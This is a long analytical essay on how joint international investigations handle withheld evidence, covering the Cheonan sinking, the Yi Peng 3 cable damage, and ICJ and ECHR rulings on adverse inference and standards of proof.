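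Foreign members saw more than the public did, though their access varied. The evidence is a report by the United Nations Command, the US-led command that oversees the southern side of the Korean armistice, which reviewed the findings over one week in May. *Letter dated 23 July 2010 from the Permanent Representative* (Rice, 2010) forwarded the report to the Security Council. Officers from Sweden, Poland and Switzerland observed the review as neutrals and could attend everything except the intelligence briefing. The Swedish officer, whose country had an arrangement that allowed more disclosure, received a "scrubbed" version of that briefing, while the other two heard selected intelligence in a separate one. The neutral commission they served on agreed that the sinking had violated the armistice, "based on the information made available", and asked for the same access in future as the countries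 that send troops. Its agreement is stronger evidence about the wreck and the torpedo parts, which the officers could look at, than about the submarines.

At least one Korean member, Shin Sang-cheol, complained that the group had not given him the ship's course, the navy's tactical track data or the thermal video, and that it had assumed a torpedo from the start. The opposition Democratic Party had recommended Shin. *The PSPD's Stance on the Naval Vessel Cheonan Sinking*, a critical report that Kwak, Kim and Lee (2010) wrote for the civic group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, recounts his complaint. In April, The Korea Times (2010) had cited a news agency report that the team had checked the track data. Both accounts could be true if some members read the data and did not pass it on. The military sued Shin for defamation, which probably discouraged other members from voicing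 doubts.

The public received even less information. The defence ministry refused all 16 items that Kwak and colleagues' organisation requested, including the ship's route and communications. The ministry's handling of video from a thermal camera on the island did particular damage to its credibility. *Ban on release of sinking image of Cheonan lawful* (Lee, 2010) reports that the ministry called the first clip the only footage, then produced another days later. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Did the Ministry of National Defense Just Release Patchwork Data Again?*, the ministry first released an edited 80-second clip and eventually the full original, about 40 minutes long. Yet some footage was still undisclosed in December 2010, when a Seoul court let the ministry keep it secret because it could reveal which area the Marines were watching and where their guard posts stood. That reason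 is specific and believable. The court also upheld the refusal to release the ship's logbook and the commanders' orders, on the vaguer ground that they could compromise the navy's defence posture.

Each of these records would have tested a particular explanation. The track data would show whether the ship had crossed shallow rock before it broke up, and the radio traffic would show whether the crew had reported trouble before 21:22, the official time of the explosion. At 23:01 that night, another warship, the Sokcho, fired 133 rounds at a radar contact moving at about 43 knots. The UN Command accepted that the contact had been birds, but anyone who suspects it was a fleeing boat would need the radar data to check.

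### From fifteen explanations to two

Investigators began with 15 possible causes and soon ruled out 13, according to the report that Rice forwarded. The remaining two were a torpedo exploding under the keel and a moored influence mine, which floats on a cable and explodes when it senses a ship. The table groups the main explanations by the traces each should have left.

| Explanation | Traces it should leave | What investigators reported |
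|---|---|---|
| Explosion inside the ship | Plates pushed outward, burns, scorched wiring | Keel and bottom plates bent upward, wires cut without heat, no burns |
| Torpedo or mine touching the hull | A hole, with fragments in the hull and crew | No fragment wounds in the dead |
| Grounding | Scrapes along the bottom and no blast signal | A blast signal at several stations |
| Metal fatigue | A crack along welds or stressed joints, with little bending | Sharp upward bending around the break |
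| Collision | Damage on the side of impact and a second damaged vessel | The nearest friendly ship 26.5 nautical miles away |
| Explosion below the hull without contact | Keel bent upward, little heat, two pressure pulses | All three |

The case against an ordinary accident is fairly strong, partly because much of the evidence came from outside the navy. Che, Kim and Lee (2012), in *Infrasound signals coupled from an underwater explosion*, describe seismic and low-frequency sound signals recorded on the island and sound signals recorded by five arrays on the mainland. Their employer, the Korea Institute of Geoscience and Mineral Resources, is a civilian state body. Its instruments also established the time of the event, which helped because the defence ministry kept changing the time it gave for several days.

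Witness testimony supports the official account less strongly. A sentry described a white pillar about 100 metres high that lasted two or three seconds, which would be consistent with a plume of water from an explosion. Kwak and colleagues object that the ministry had earlier reported no such plume and that lookouts on the ship denied seeing one.

Investigators needed pieces of the weapon to determine whether it was a torpedo or a mine. On 10 May two trawlers began dragging the seabed with a special net, and on 15 May they brought up propellers, a motor and a steering section. The UN Command report gives the same coordinates for this find and the explosion, to the nearest second of arc, or roughly 30 metres. The parts matched drawings of the CHT-02D, a torpedo that North Korea had offered for export and that carries up to 250 kg of explosive. Someone had written "No. 1" in Korean inside the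 propulsion section. Investigators also judged the corrosion and marine growth consistent with a few weeks in the water.

The torpedo parts are the best evidence against a mine. If they came from the weapon that sank the ship, how the experts read the sound signals matters little. Sceptics therefore have to argue that the parts were old debris or that someone planted them. The government made this easier to argue when it showed a drawing of the wrong torpedo at its televised briefing. A Russian navy team also examined the evidence, but Moscow never published its findings.

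### Estimating the charge from the bubble pulse

The two pressure pulses offer a way to estimate the size of the charge without any military data. An underwater explosion first sends out a shock wave. The gas it leaves behind forms a bubble, which swells until the surrounding water pushes it back. When the bubble collapses and rebounds, it sends out a second pulse. A larger charge makes a larger bubble, which takes longer to collapse, while deeper water squeezes the bubble harder and shortens the interval. A common approximation for open water is:

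T = 2.11 × W^(1/3) / (d + 10)^(5/6)

T is the interval between the two pulses in seconds, W is the charge in kilograms of TNT, and d is its depth in metres. The 10 represents atmospheric pressure, which equals the pressure of about ten metres of water.

The official torpedo can be represented as a 250 kg charge at a depth of 9 metres. The cube root of 250 is 6.30, and 19 to the power of 5/6 is 11.63, so T = 2.11 × 6.30 / 11.63, or about 1.14 seconds. The seismologists So Gu Kim and Yefim Gitterman argued in 2012 for a much smaller charge, 136 kg at about 8 metres. The cube root of 136 is 5.14, and 18 to the power of 5/6 is 11.12, which gives about 0.98 seconds. The intervals differ by only about a sixth of a second, although the official charge is nearly twice as large.

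The official investigators reported an interval of 1.1 seconds. Kim, in *Forensic seismology for an underwater explosion vis-à-vis the ROKS Cheonan Sinking*, puts it at 0.998 seconds, which implies a smaller charge, and links that charge to a land control mine, a type that South Korea had once laid near the island and abandoned. Because the interval depends on the cube root of the charge, a small difference in the interval implies a much larger difference in the charge. At a depth of 8 metres, 1.1 seconds implies a charge of about 195 kg, and 0.998 seconds about 145 kg.

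The interval also can't determine the charge and the depth separately, as these results from the formula show.

| Charge (kg of TNT) | Depth (m) | Interval (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 136 | 5.6 | 1.10 |
| 136 | 8 | 0.98 |
| 136 | 44 | 0.39 |
| 250 | 9 | 1.14 |
| 250 | 9.9 | 1.10 |
| 250 | 12.6 | 0.99 |

A torpedo-sized charge and a mine-sized one can both produce the official reading of the interval if their depths differ by about four metres. Either can also produce a reading close to Kim's. To identify the weapon from the interval, an analyst needs a depth estimate from another source, usually a model of the hull damage.

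The formula is inexact because it ignores the hull and the nearby surface. When Kim modelled 136 kg at a depth of 8 metres and 5 metres to port, the interval was 1.030 seconds, against 0.98 from the formula, a difference of about half the gap between the two competing readings. Torpedo warheads also often contain aluminium powder, which puts more energy into the bubble than the same weight of TNT, so a real 250 kg warhead at 9 metres would probably give an interval longer than 1.14 seconds. This counts somewhat against the official estimate, although a slightly deeper explosion would offset the increase.

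The calculation rules out a 136 kg mine lying on the bottom. The sea there is about 44 metres deep, and a mine at that depth would have produced an interval of about 0.39 seconds, which nobody reported. Supporters of the mine explanation therefore have to explain how a mine came to be within about ten metres of the surface.

Hull damage could have decided between the two charges, since the larger one should bend more steel. The official group's simulations pointed to a charge of 200 to 300 kg at a depth of 6 to 9 metres, about 3 metres left of the centre of the gas turbine room. But Kwak and colleagues complain that the group had not finished this work when it announced its findings on 20 May, and it had raised the gas turbine room only the day before. The physicist Seunghun Lee and the political scientist J.J. Suh objected in *Rush to Judgment* (2010) that the group had not produced a simulation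 in which the bubble severed the ship. The group later described the bottom plates of the turbine room as hollowed in the shape of a bubble. That fits its account, and the plates were raised too late to have shaped the original conclusion, but the people who judged the fit were the same ones who had reached that conclusion.

Others doubt that an explosion caused the seismic signal. Earlier researchers had attributed its peaks, at around 8.5 hertz and multiples of that frequency, to a column of water vibrating after the blast. Kim and Caresta (2014), in *What Really Caused the ROKS Cheonan Warship Sinking?*, found this highly doubtful and suggested a collision with a submarine about 113 metres long. Their criticism of the water column explanation may be right, but the collision is hard to accept because it does not explain the two sound pulses, and no damaged submarine of that size has been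 found.

### Residues, ink and injuries

The official group also relied on a white, aluminium-rich powder found on both the hull and the torpedo parts. It identified the powder as aluminium oxide without a crystal structure, which it expected an explosion to produce. If both deposits came from the same blast, they would link the torpedo to the ship. To check this, the group set off 15 grams of explosive in a tank holding 4.5 tonnes of seawater and compared the residue with the powder.

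Lee and Suh pointed out that the samples did not match. X-ray diffraction, which detects crystals, showed crystalline aluminium in the residue from the tank but not in the powder from the ship or the torpedo. Lee also melted aluminium in a furnace and cooled it in water, and it formed crystals.

The group answered in the Nautilus Institute's *Response to “Rush to Judgment”* (2010). It attributed the crystals to the way the residue was tested. The tank had produced so little residue that technicians had to test it while it was still stuck to an aluminium plate. The group dismissed the furnace test because Lee had heated his aluminium to 1,100°C for 40 minutes, whereas an explosion exceeds 3,000°C and ends within a thousandth of a second.

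Both replies are reasonable, but the first means the group's own experiment produced no clean sample for comparison. The test charge was also nearly 17,000 times smaller than the supposed warhead. Repeating the test with a larger charge and a plate of another material would have cost little compared with raising a warship. Scientists at the University of Manitoba, who analysed the hull residue separately, found that it contained too much oxygen to be plain aluminium oxide. It seems safest to give the powder little weight and to link the torpedo to the ship by where its parts were found.

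Another objection was that the heat should have burned off the handwritten "No. 1". The group's reply to this one was stronger. The writing was at the back of the torpedo, behind more than four metres of battery, in a section already filled with cold seawater. According to the group's model, the growing bubble would have thrown the motor 30 to 40 metres clear. The lubricant near the motor had not burned either.

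Both sides used the crew's injuries as evidence. Kwak and colleagues argued that a torpedo should have caused burns and burst eardrums, and the official group answered that a bubble under the hull throws people about and breaks bones. The lack of burns is good evidence against an explosion inside the ship or touching it. It is much less useful for distinguishing a blast below the hull from a collision, since either would break sailors' bones.

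Critics also asked why the Cheonan's sonar had not detected a torpedo. The military said the old equipment had only about an even chance of detecting one in water that shallow. If so, the lack of a detection was about twice as likely without a torpedo as with one. That is weak evidence against the official account, and the recovered torpedo parts easily outweigh it.

### What Swedish investigators saw aboard the Yi Peng 3

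In November 2024 two communications cables broke in the Baltic Sea, and suspicion fell on the Yi Peng 3, a Chinese bulk carrier. The ship then lay at anchor in international waters for five weeks. Lloyd's List reported that representatives of Sweden, Finland, Germany and Denmark were able to board during that time. Sweden, which had declined to share its Nord Stream material two years earlier, had asked for access.

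China led the investigation and Sweden took part as an observer, according to AP's *Swedish report finds no evidence a Chinese-flagged ship intentionally damaged Baltic Sea*. The Swedes could look at the ship and photograph the windlass, the winch that raises and lowers the anchor. But China kept jurisdiction over the vessel and prohibited criminal investigation and the recording of interviews on board, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Swedish probe finds no conclusive evidence of deliberate cable damage* (2025). Without recordings, investigators can't easily compare what different sailors said or have a second interpreter check the translation. The Swedes also worked under time pressure and admitted that bad weather had rushed some of the work.

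The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority concluded in its April 2025 report that the ship had severed both cables and had dragged its port anchor for a day and a half over 180 nautical miles, DW reported. The authority left open whether the crew had released the anchor deliberately or had failed to notice that it had dropped by accident. Capacity reported that investigators knew little about the moment the anchor went down. The authority decided against a full accident investigation because the damage had happened in international waters and the ship was Chinese.

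An expert quoted by Lloyd's List called it "highly implausible" that a crew would fail to notice for so long. The distance and time give him some support, since they imply an average speed of about five knots, less than half the usual speed of a bulk carrier, and officers normally notice when their ship is that slow. But heavy weather slows ships too, and a crew might notice the loss of speed without guessing the reason. An anchor could also drop by accident, and the crew could realise this later and keep quiet. A recording from the bridge could help distinguish these possibilities, as could an engine log showing whether someone had raised the power to compensate.

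News outlets ran accurate but opposite headlines about the same report. AP led with the lack of evidence for sabotage, while The Record's *Sweden concludes that it cannot rule out sabotage over subsea cable break* led with the possibility of it. Investigators can list in their first paragraph the explanations they could not rule out and the evidence they did not get, so that readers don't mistake "no evidence of intent" for a finding of accident. Swedish prosecutors were still running their own investigation when the report came out.

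### Cause, identity and intent

Outside evidence is most useful for establishing the physical cause, because forces leave traces in metal, on the seabed and on seismographs whether or not anyone intended to record them. In both cases investigators could exclude most alternative causes, and the remaining dispute over the Cheonan is mainly about which weapon exploded near the hull.

Identity is harder, since investigators need something that links the object to its owner. The Yi Peng 3 was easy to identify because the ship was there to inspect. For the Cheonan, the link to a North Korean manufacturer rests on physical parts and an export drawing. The claim that a North Korean submarine fired the torpedo rests much more on secret intelligence, which placed a few small submarines and a support ship away from their base for several days around the sinking. Outsiders could accept the first claim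 and reserve judgement on the second. The Security Council came close to this position in the statement that the United Nations (2010) published, which deplored the attack without naming an attacker. (How sure investigators should be before they name a state is a separate question.)

Outside evidence usually can't establish intent unless the physical cause is very unlikely to have been an accident. Someone has to load, aim and fire a homing torpedo, so a torpedo implies a deliberate attack. An abandoned mine could have sunk the Cheonan without anyone meaning to that night, which is why the dispute over whether the charge was 136 or 250 kg matters so much. An anchor leaves the same furrow in the seabed whether a sailor released it or a brake failed.

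Even proof that the Yi Peng 3's crew acted deliberately would not show who they were acting for. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2025) compared several explanations and noted that involvement by China's central authorities would signal hostile intent from Beijing. A captain who had taken money from someone else would call for a very different response. Evidence of who was behind it would be in messages, payments and orders, which a search of the seabed can't find.

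Reconstruction can narrow investigators' request for access. A state that refuses to open its naval archive may still let a trusted reader check ten minutes of bridge audio, or the Cheonan's track for the half hour before 21:22. If the state refuses even that, investigators can publish their predictions of what the record contains, and others can test those predictions if the record is ever released.

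## Deciding what a refusal proves and how much proof is enough

A state may refuse even a narrow request, such as one for ten minutes of bridge audio. Investigators then have to decide whether the refusal is itself evidence. If they treat it as a sign that the withheld evidence would hurt the state, they are drawing an adverse inference. How much that inference matters depends on the standard of proof, or how sure investigators must be before they state a finding. A suspicious refusal might settle a close case under a lenient standard but will rarely change the result under a strict one.

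### The Corfu Channel mines

On 22 October 1946, two British cruisers and two destroyers sailed through the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. One destroyer hit a mine, and the other hit another while towing the damaged ship. Three weeks later, the British navy swept the strait against Albania's wishes and cut 22 moored mines. The International Court of Justice (1949), the United Nations court for disputes between states, had to decide whether Albania was responsible for the explosions and whether Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty, although each government controlled evidence that the other needed.

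Albania argued that the passage had been a political mission and that the ships had orders to report on its coastal defences. One destroyer's commander had mentioned orders known as XCU in his report, next to a description of those defences, so the Court asked Britain for the orders. Britain's representative cited naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about them. The representative did say that the orders dealt only with what to do if someone fired on the ships from the shore.

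The Court held that it could not draw any conclusion from the refusal that differed from what the events showed. The ships had sailed in line, with their guns in the normal peacetime position, and had not opened fire even after the explosions. By fourteen votes to two, the judges found that the passage had not violated Albania's sovereignty.

The ruling does not go as far as Croatia suggested in the *Blaškić* case. The Court could decide without the orders because it had other evidence of how the ships behaved. But much of that evidence came from British officers and a British commander's telegram, and so from the same navy that withheld the orders. Investigators today should be more wary than the judges were of relying on evidence from the party that withheld the data.

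Britain had no access to Albania's coast and could not prove who had laid the mines. It accused two Yugoslav warships of laying them with Albania's connivance, and relied on a naval officer who said he had seen mines loaded onto the ships. The Court did not consider this enough for "a charge of such exceptional gravity against a State". As a fallback, Britain argued that Albania must at least have known about the minefield.

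The judges would not presume that Albania knew about the mines merely because they were in its waters, and they refused to shift the burden of proof from Britain to Albania. But because a state often can't get direct proof of what happened on territory that another state controls, they allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

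Albania's behaviour supplied part of that evidence. It watched the strait closely. Its gunners had fired towards British cruisers that May, and its lookouts had orders to report every movement in the channel. Yet it opened no inquiry into the explosions, and when it protested to the United Nations about the British sweep, it did not complain that anyone had mined its waters.

The remaining evidence came from the Court's experts, who estimated that the minelayers had spent two to two and a half hours in the area and had passed within about 500 metres of the coast. On a moonless night in January 1949, the experts used a small motor ship with no lights to test what a lookout could have noticed. Observers at St George's Monastery, where Albania said it had a lookout post, heard the engine from 1,800 metres away and could see the ship from up to about 1,900 metres. The Court held Albania responsible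 by eleven votes to five, finding that Albania must have known about the mines and had warned nobody.

Judge Zoričić, who dissented, objected that nobody knew the date of the minelaying or the weather at the time. The monastery was also 2,000 metres from the nearest mine, so lookouts there might have seen ships pass without realising that the ships were laying mines. His objection suggests that "no room for reasonable doubt" overstates the strength of the evidence. Albania's silence about the minefield is harder to explain, although Zoričić thought little could be inferred from the conduct of a new and inexperienced government.

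The Court reasoned from Albania's conduct and the layout of the coast, and did not penalise Albania for withholding a document. Joint investigators can reason the same way when one member controls the place where the evidence is, but they can't simply take the evidence. The Court unanimously found that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the channel, which Britain said it had done to secure the mines before anyone could remove them. A right to seize evidence abroad would in practice belong to the most powerful states. The judges still relied on the mines the sweep had found.

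### Blacked-out minutes in Bosnia v. Serbia

Bosnia and Herzegovina later accused Serbia before the same court of responsibility for genocide in the Bosnian war of 1992–95. It had to show that the acts of Bosnian Serb forces counted legally as acts of Serbia. The minutes of the Supreme Defence Council in Belgrade were an obvious place to look for proof, but Bosnia had only redacted copies. Serbia's representative said the council had classified the documents as a military secret and the government had classified them on national security grounds.

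Bosnia asked the Court to order Serbia to produce complete copies of the redacted documents, to draw its own conclusions from the redactions, and to make Serbia disprove its link to the killings. The International Court of Justice (2007) left the burden of proof on Bosnia and did not request the complete copies, observing that Bosnia already had extensive documents, especially from the Yugoslavia tribunal. The judges wrote only that they had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion about the redactions, and they did not announce any conclusion from them. They also did not find that Serbia had breached a duty to cooperate by withholding the passages, which they had never ordered it to produce. They cleared Serbia of committing genocide itself but held that it had failed to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica.

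The International Court of Justice's reason for not requesting the minutes is weak. Thousands of pages about killings in Bosnia do not replace a record of what leaders in Belgrade decided. The Court's vice-president, Awn Shawkat Al-Khasawneh, made a similar criticism in his dissent, arguing that the Court should have required unedited copies or, failing that, allowed Bosnia to rely more freely on inference. IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* quotes his view that the documents could reasonably be expected to shed light on the central questions. He was in effect asking for the treatment Britain received in 1949.

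Some evidence also pointed to Serbia's motive. A press report reproduced in memoria.cat's *Srebrenica, la vergonya d'Europa* cites lawyers who described how the Yugoslavia tribunal obtained the minutes. They said Belgrade officials argued national security but made clear that they wanted passages removed to protect Serbia's position at the International Court of Justice. If the lawyers are right, the redactions support an adverse inference much better than Britain's refusal did. Extracts from the minutes later appeared in a book published in Montenegro. According to an article listed by Balkan Witness, a website that collects writing on the Balkan wars, the extracts contain hints that the ruling may have been wrong.

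### The secret decision on Katyn

In 1940 the Soviet secret police killed thousands of Polish prisoners of war, many of them in the Katyn forest. Russian prosecutors closed their investigation of the massacre in September 2004, and the authorities classified the decision explaining why. In Janowiec v. Russia, relatives of the victims took Russia to the European Court of Human Rights. The court repeatedly asked for a copy of the decision, and Russia refused each time.

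Article 38 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires states to provide "all necessary facilities" for the court's work. If a government withholds information without a satisfactory explanation, the court's case law allows the judges to infer that the applicants' allegations are well founded, and also to find that the government has breached Article 38. This rule is considerably firmer than the one in Bosnia v. Serbia.

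The judges rejected Russia's explanation. Russia argued that its laws prevented it from sending classified material to an international body without guarantees of confidentiality. The judges replied that a state cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. Russia also said that the decision contained information about intelligence and counterintelligence, but did not elaborate. A Moscow court had upheld the classification without examining whether releasing the decision could still do harm more than seventy years after the killings. Poland, which took part in the case, pointed out that Russia had given two different accounts of who had classified the documents.

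The court could also have protected the decision by restricting who saw it or, in an extreme case, holding a hearing behind closed doors, but Russia never asked for either. Russia complained that the court's rules contained no penalty for leaks. That is a reasonable worry for a state with information that still needs to be secret, but Russia could have proposed stricter terms. In an earlier case, the court had said that a government with genuine security concerns should edit out the sensitive passages or summarise the relevant facts.

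On 21 October 2013 the Grand Chamber, the court's panel for its most important cases, held unanimously that Russia had breached Article 38. It drew no inference about the massacre. Russia had joined the convention only in 1998, and most of the judges held that they had no jurisdiction to rule on the investigation. An inference about who killed the prisoners would have added little, because the Soviet Union had accepted responsibility in 1990. The judges awarded the relatives neither compensation nor legal costs, so Russia suffered only some embarrassment for the breach.

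The judges were less united at an earlier stage of the case. In a partial dissent, some of them noted that the European Court of Human Rights had previously accepted that states need some "discretion" over confidential official documents. They also thought the document mattered less once the court could not rule on the investigation. The Grand Chamber rejected a similar argument from Russia and held that states must cooperate whatever the outcome of the case.

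Joint investigators should separate the two questions in the same way. They can report that a member broke its promise to share records, without guessing what the records contain. The promise must be clear enough for investigators to tell when a member has broken it, and the Hague wording, "as fully as they may think possible", is too vague for that.

### Four standards of proof

Bosnia and Serbia also disagreed about how sure the judges had to be. Bosnia argued that a claim about a broken treaty needed only to be more likely true than not, while Serbia wanted proof that left no room for reasonable doubt. Investigators usually choose among four standards, which the table lists from least to most demanding.

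| Standard | What it requires | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds to believe | A sensible person would have good reason to accept the claim, though it could still prove wrong | Most UN human rights commissions of inquiry; judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal issuing international arrest warrants |
| Balance of probabilities | The claim is more likely true than not | Civil courts in common-law countries |
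| Clear and convincing evidence | The claim is highly probable | American courts in some serious civil matters, such as fraud; the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No sensible alternative explanation remains | Criminal courts; the European Court of Human Rights when it decides whether a state is responsible |

The balance of probabilities is the only standard of proof with an obvious numerical threshold, which is anything above 50%. Two rival explanations can both meet the standard of reasonable grounds. Investigators of the Yi Peng 3 might have had reasonable grounds to believe that its crew dropped the anchor deliberately, and also reasonable grounds to believe that it fell by accident, but only one of those explanations could have been more likely than not.

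In 2007, the International Court of Justice chose its own wording for the standard of proof instead of either side's. It required "fully conclusive" evidence that genocide had occurred and that the acts were attributable to Serbia, which is close to the criminal standard. For the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent and punish genocide, it required "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation". Like the Court, a joint investigation can set a separate standard for each finding.

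Investigators outside a criminal trial do not have to use the criminal standard of proof. Aksenova and Bergsmo, who compare international trials with other fact-finding, note that trials decide individual guilt, while the aims of fact-finding missions vary with their mandates. A safety investigator who waited for certainty would leave a dangerous fuel switch in service. An inquiry that names a state as an attacker may provoke sanctions or a war, so it needs much stronger evidence than one that identifies a mechanical fault.

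Requiring stronger proof for more serious accusations also means that a guilty party gains more by withholding a single record. Allowing freer use of circumstantial evidence, as the Court did in Corfu, partly remedies this. Investigators can also agree before they start that, if they can't prove beyond reasonable doubt who was responsible, they will report what they can establish on the balance of probabilities and label it as such.

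### Intelligence confidence is a different measure

Intelligence agencies often attach "low", "moderate" or "high" confidence to a judgement, and readers easily mistake this for a standard of proof. American agencies use confidence to describe the quality of the sources and reasoning behind an estimate. They express the likelihood of an event separately, on a published scale where "likely" means 55 to 80% and "almost certain" means 95 to 99%.

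An analyst's confidence in a judgment is separate from how likely the analyst thinks the event is. An analyst who has examined a coin thoroughly can have high confidence that it will land heads half the time, while one with a single untested informant might call an attack likely with low confidence. A statement that an agency has "high confidence" in a state's guilt therefore can't be placed in the table of standards without more information. Investigators should ask how likely the agency thinks the claim is, what kinds of sources support it, and whether those sources are independent of each other.

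They should also consider who wrote the assessment and when. In 2007 the International Court of Justice repeated guidance from an earlier case about armed conflict in the Congo. It preferred records made at the time by people with direct knowledge, and it paid particular attention to reliable evidence in which a state's representatives acknowledged unfavourable facts. It would treat with caution evidence prepared specially for the case or drawn from a single source. A declassified summary that a data holder writes for an investigation raises both of these concerns. The American statement about the MH17 missile launch, for example, may well be true, but the original sensor record would deserve much more weight.

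### How much a refusal changes the odds

Investigators can use Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, to estimate how strongly a refusal suggests that a party is responsible. The estimate depends on how much more often a responsible party would refuse than an innocent one. The refusal rates in the following example are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

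Suppose the other evidence leaves a 50% chance that a state was responsible. A responsible state would refuse to release its records 90% of the time. An innocent state with military secrets would refuse 80% of the time, to protect its sensors and sources. In 200 such cases, half with a responsible state and half with an innocent one, 90 responsible states and 80 innocent ones would refuse. Responsible states would account for 90 of the 170 refusals, or 53%, so a refusal raises the probability that the state was responsible from 50% to 53%.

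Now suppose the investigators had offered protected access, such as letting a trusted reader see the records in private. A responsible state would still refuse 90% of the time, since the reader would discover the truth. An innocent state would refuse only 30% of the time, because it could accept and still protect most of its secrets. Out of 100 responsible states and 100 innocent ones, 90 and 30 would refuse, so 75% of the states that refuse would be responsible. The offer is easy for investigators to make, and it makes a refusal far more informative.

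Acceptance would also be evidence, even before the reader opened the file. Ten responsible states and 70 innocent ones would accept, so the probability of responsibility would fall from 50% to 12.5%. An innocent state therefore has a reason to accept. A responsible state might accept for the same reason if it could choose which papers the reader saw. This is another reason to let the reader ask for more.

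The calculation is easier to reuse with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false:

odds after the refusal = odds before the refusal × (how often a responsible party refuses / how often an innocent party refuses)

The fraction is 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125, for an ordinary refusal and 0.9 / 0.3, or 3, for a refusal of protected access. The next table uses these ratios to show how likely responsibility must already be if a refusal is to raise that probability to a given level. For illustration, it sets clear and convincing evidence at 75% and proof beyond reasonable doubt at 95%, although courts have not agreed on either figure.

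| Level to reach | Probability needed before an ordinary refusal | Probability needed before a refusal of protected access |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (balance of probabilities) | 47% | 25% |
| 75% (clear and convincing, roughly) | 73% | 50% |
| 95% (beyond reasonable doubt, roughly) | 94% | 86% |

An ordinary refusal almost never decides a case. A refusal of protected access can decide one on the balance of probabilities, but it can help prove a case beyond reasonable doubt only if the other evidence is already strong. This makes the outcome in the Corfu Channel case easier to accept, because navies routinely keep their orders secret, so Britain's refusal to release them for use in court was weak evidence.

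The example's biggest flaw is that it includes only two kinds of state. A third kind didn't carry out the attack but is hiding something else, such as a negligent commander. South Korea was the victim in the Cheonan case and still withheld its own ship's track. Suppose the three kinds are equally likely at the start, and the third kind refuses protected access 90% of the time, as the responsible kind does. A refusal then raises the probability that the state is responsible only from 33% to 43%, and the state is just as likely to be the third kind. Investigators who leave out the third kind will accuse some governments of attacks they didn't carry out.

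Investigators can also easily overcount repeated refusals. A state that withholds its radar tracks, video and radio traffic may be following one policy, so multiplying the odds by three for each refusal would count one decision three times. If it gives different reasons for different records, or releases some and not others, the separate refusals may provide more evidence.

### When investigators should draw an adverse inference

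The main argument for adverse inference is deterrence. If a refusal never counts against anyone, a party with a damaging record always does better by withholding it. Economists have a stronger version of this argument, called unravelling. Suppose ten captains hold logs that range from spotless to damning, and investigators treat every silent captain as average for the silent group. Captains with better logs than average will publish them. The average for the remaining captains then falls, which gives the best of them a reason to publish too, and this repeats until only the captain with the worst log stays silent.

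However, unravelling depends on parties losing nothing by publishing their data, which isn't true of military data. A captain whose log shows no wrongdoing may keep it secret because it shows the route of a naval patrol. Investigators who assumed the worst would punish him for having a real secret. This would most hurt states with many sensors, and those that hold an ally's data and can't release it without permission.

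Critics of adverse inference also worry that an accuser could make a demand in order to have it refused. It could ask for a year of submarine patrol records, knowing that no navy would agree, and then present the refusal as proof. Innocent and guilty states would both refuse such a demand nearly every time, so the likelihood ratio is about one and the refusal is almost no evidence of guilt. But the public may still take it as proof, and the accuser may only want the publicity.

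A harder objection is that someone has to estimate how often an innocent party would refuse. Investigators who already suspect a state will probably guess too low, and the inference will then confirm their suspicion. They can make a better estimate by looking at how the same state behaved in comparable cases. The European Court of Human Rights did something like this when Russia claimed its law stopped it from sharing files from open investigations in Chechnya. The judges observed that Russia had supplied the same kind of document in many similar cases.

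On balance, investigators should be able to draw an adverse inference from a refusal, but only under strict conditions. They should have good reason to think that the record exists and that the party holds it. Their request should name the record, cover no more than the question requires, and include an offer of protected access that addresses the stated security concern. The party should have a chance to explain its refusal, perhaps privately to someone independent. Investigators should also follow Al-Khasawneh's order of preference, pressing for the document first and turning to inference only if that fails.

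Even then, they should infer only what the record would have shown. If a state withholds half an hour of a ship's track, they can reasonably infer that the track does not support the state's account of where the ship was, but not that the ship carried saboteurs. Russia's refusal over Katyn suggested at most that the 2004 decision contained something the authorities did not want to defend in public, such as how prosecutors had classified the crime.

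A rule aimed only at open refusals would encourage parties to say that the record no longer exists. Russia avoided a refusal when it told Dutch prosecutors that it had not kept its satellite imagery of Zaroshchenske. Investigators should ask when the holder deleted the record, under what schedule, and whether it had already received a request to preserve it. Deletion under an old schedule before any request is weak evidence at best, but deletion after a request is worse than most refusals because no later agreement on access can bring the record back.

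## Writing the report when members disagree

After investigators decide how much a refusal to share data proves, they still have to write a report that at least some members will sign. Members who examined the same wreckage can disagree about who was at fault, and the member that withheld records often has a say in how the report describes the missing records. Investigators have five main options for writing the report, and each leaves later readers with a different record of the dispute.

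| Way of adopting the report | What it preserves | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous report limited to agreed facts | A text that no member can easily disown | The disputed questions, and what members gave up to reach agreement |
| Adoption by the chair or a majority | Answers to the disputed questions | How close the dissenters came to changing those answers |
| National comments appended | The objections, in the objector's own words | How the lead investigator would answer them |
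| Separate reports | Each side's full reasoning | How much the sides agree on |
| No finding | The investigators' reputation for caution | Which explanation they thought more likely |

Investigators can also combine these choices, as the Swedish authority did when it made a finding on the Yi Peng 3's anchor but none on the crew's intent.

### Two reports on the death of Nicola Calipari

On 4 March 2005, American soldiers near Baghdad fired on a car carrying Giuliana Sgrena, an Italian journalist whose kidnappers had just released her. They killed Nicola Calipari, the Italian intelligence officer escorting her, and wounded two others. Italy, an American ally with troops in Iraq, investigated the shooting jointly with the United States. At the end of April the two governments announced that the investigators "did not arrive at shared final conclusions", although they had agreed on many issues,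 according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Italy Fail to Agree on Slaying*. The American report came out on 30 April and the Italian one on 2 May.

The two sides agreed on the car's route. Arie's *Dueling views of the Sgrena shooting* recounts that the Toyota was heading south on a road the US military called Route Vernon when it reached a checkpoint where soldiers were stopping traffic bound for the airport highway. Both sides also concluded that nobody had meant to kill Calipari. They disagreed about whether the car approached at a reasonable speed, and whether the driver slowed down or accelerated after the soldiers' warnings.

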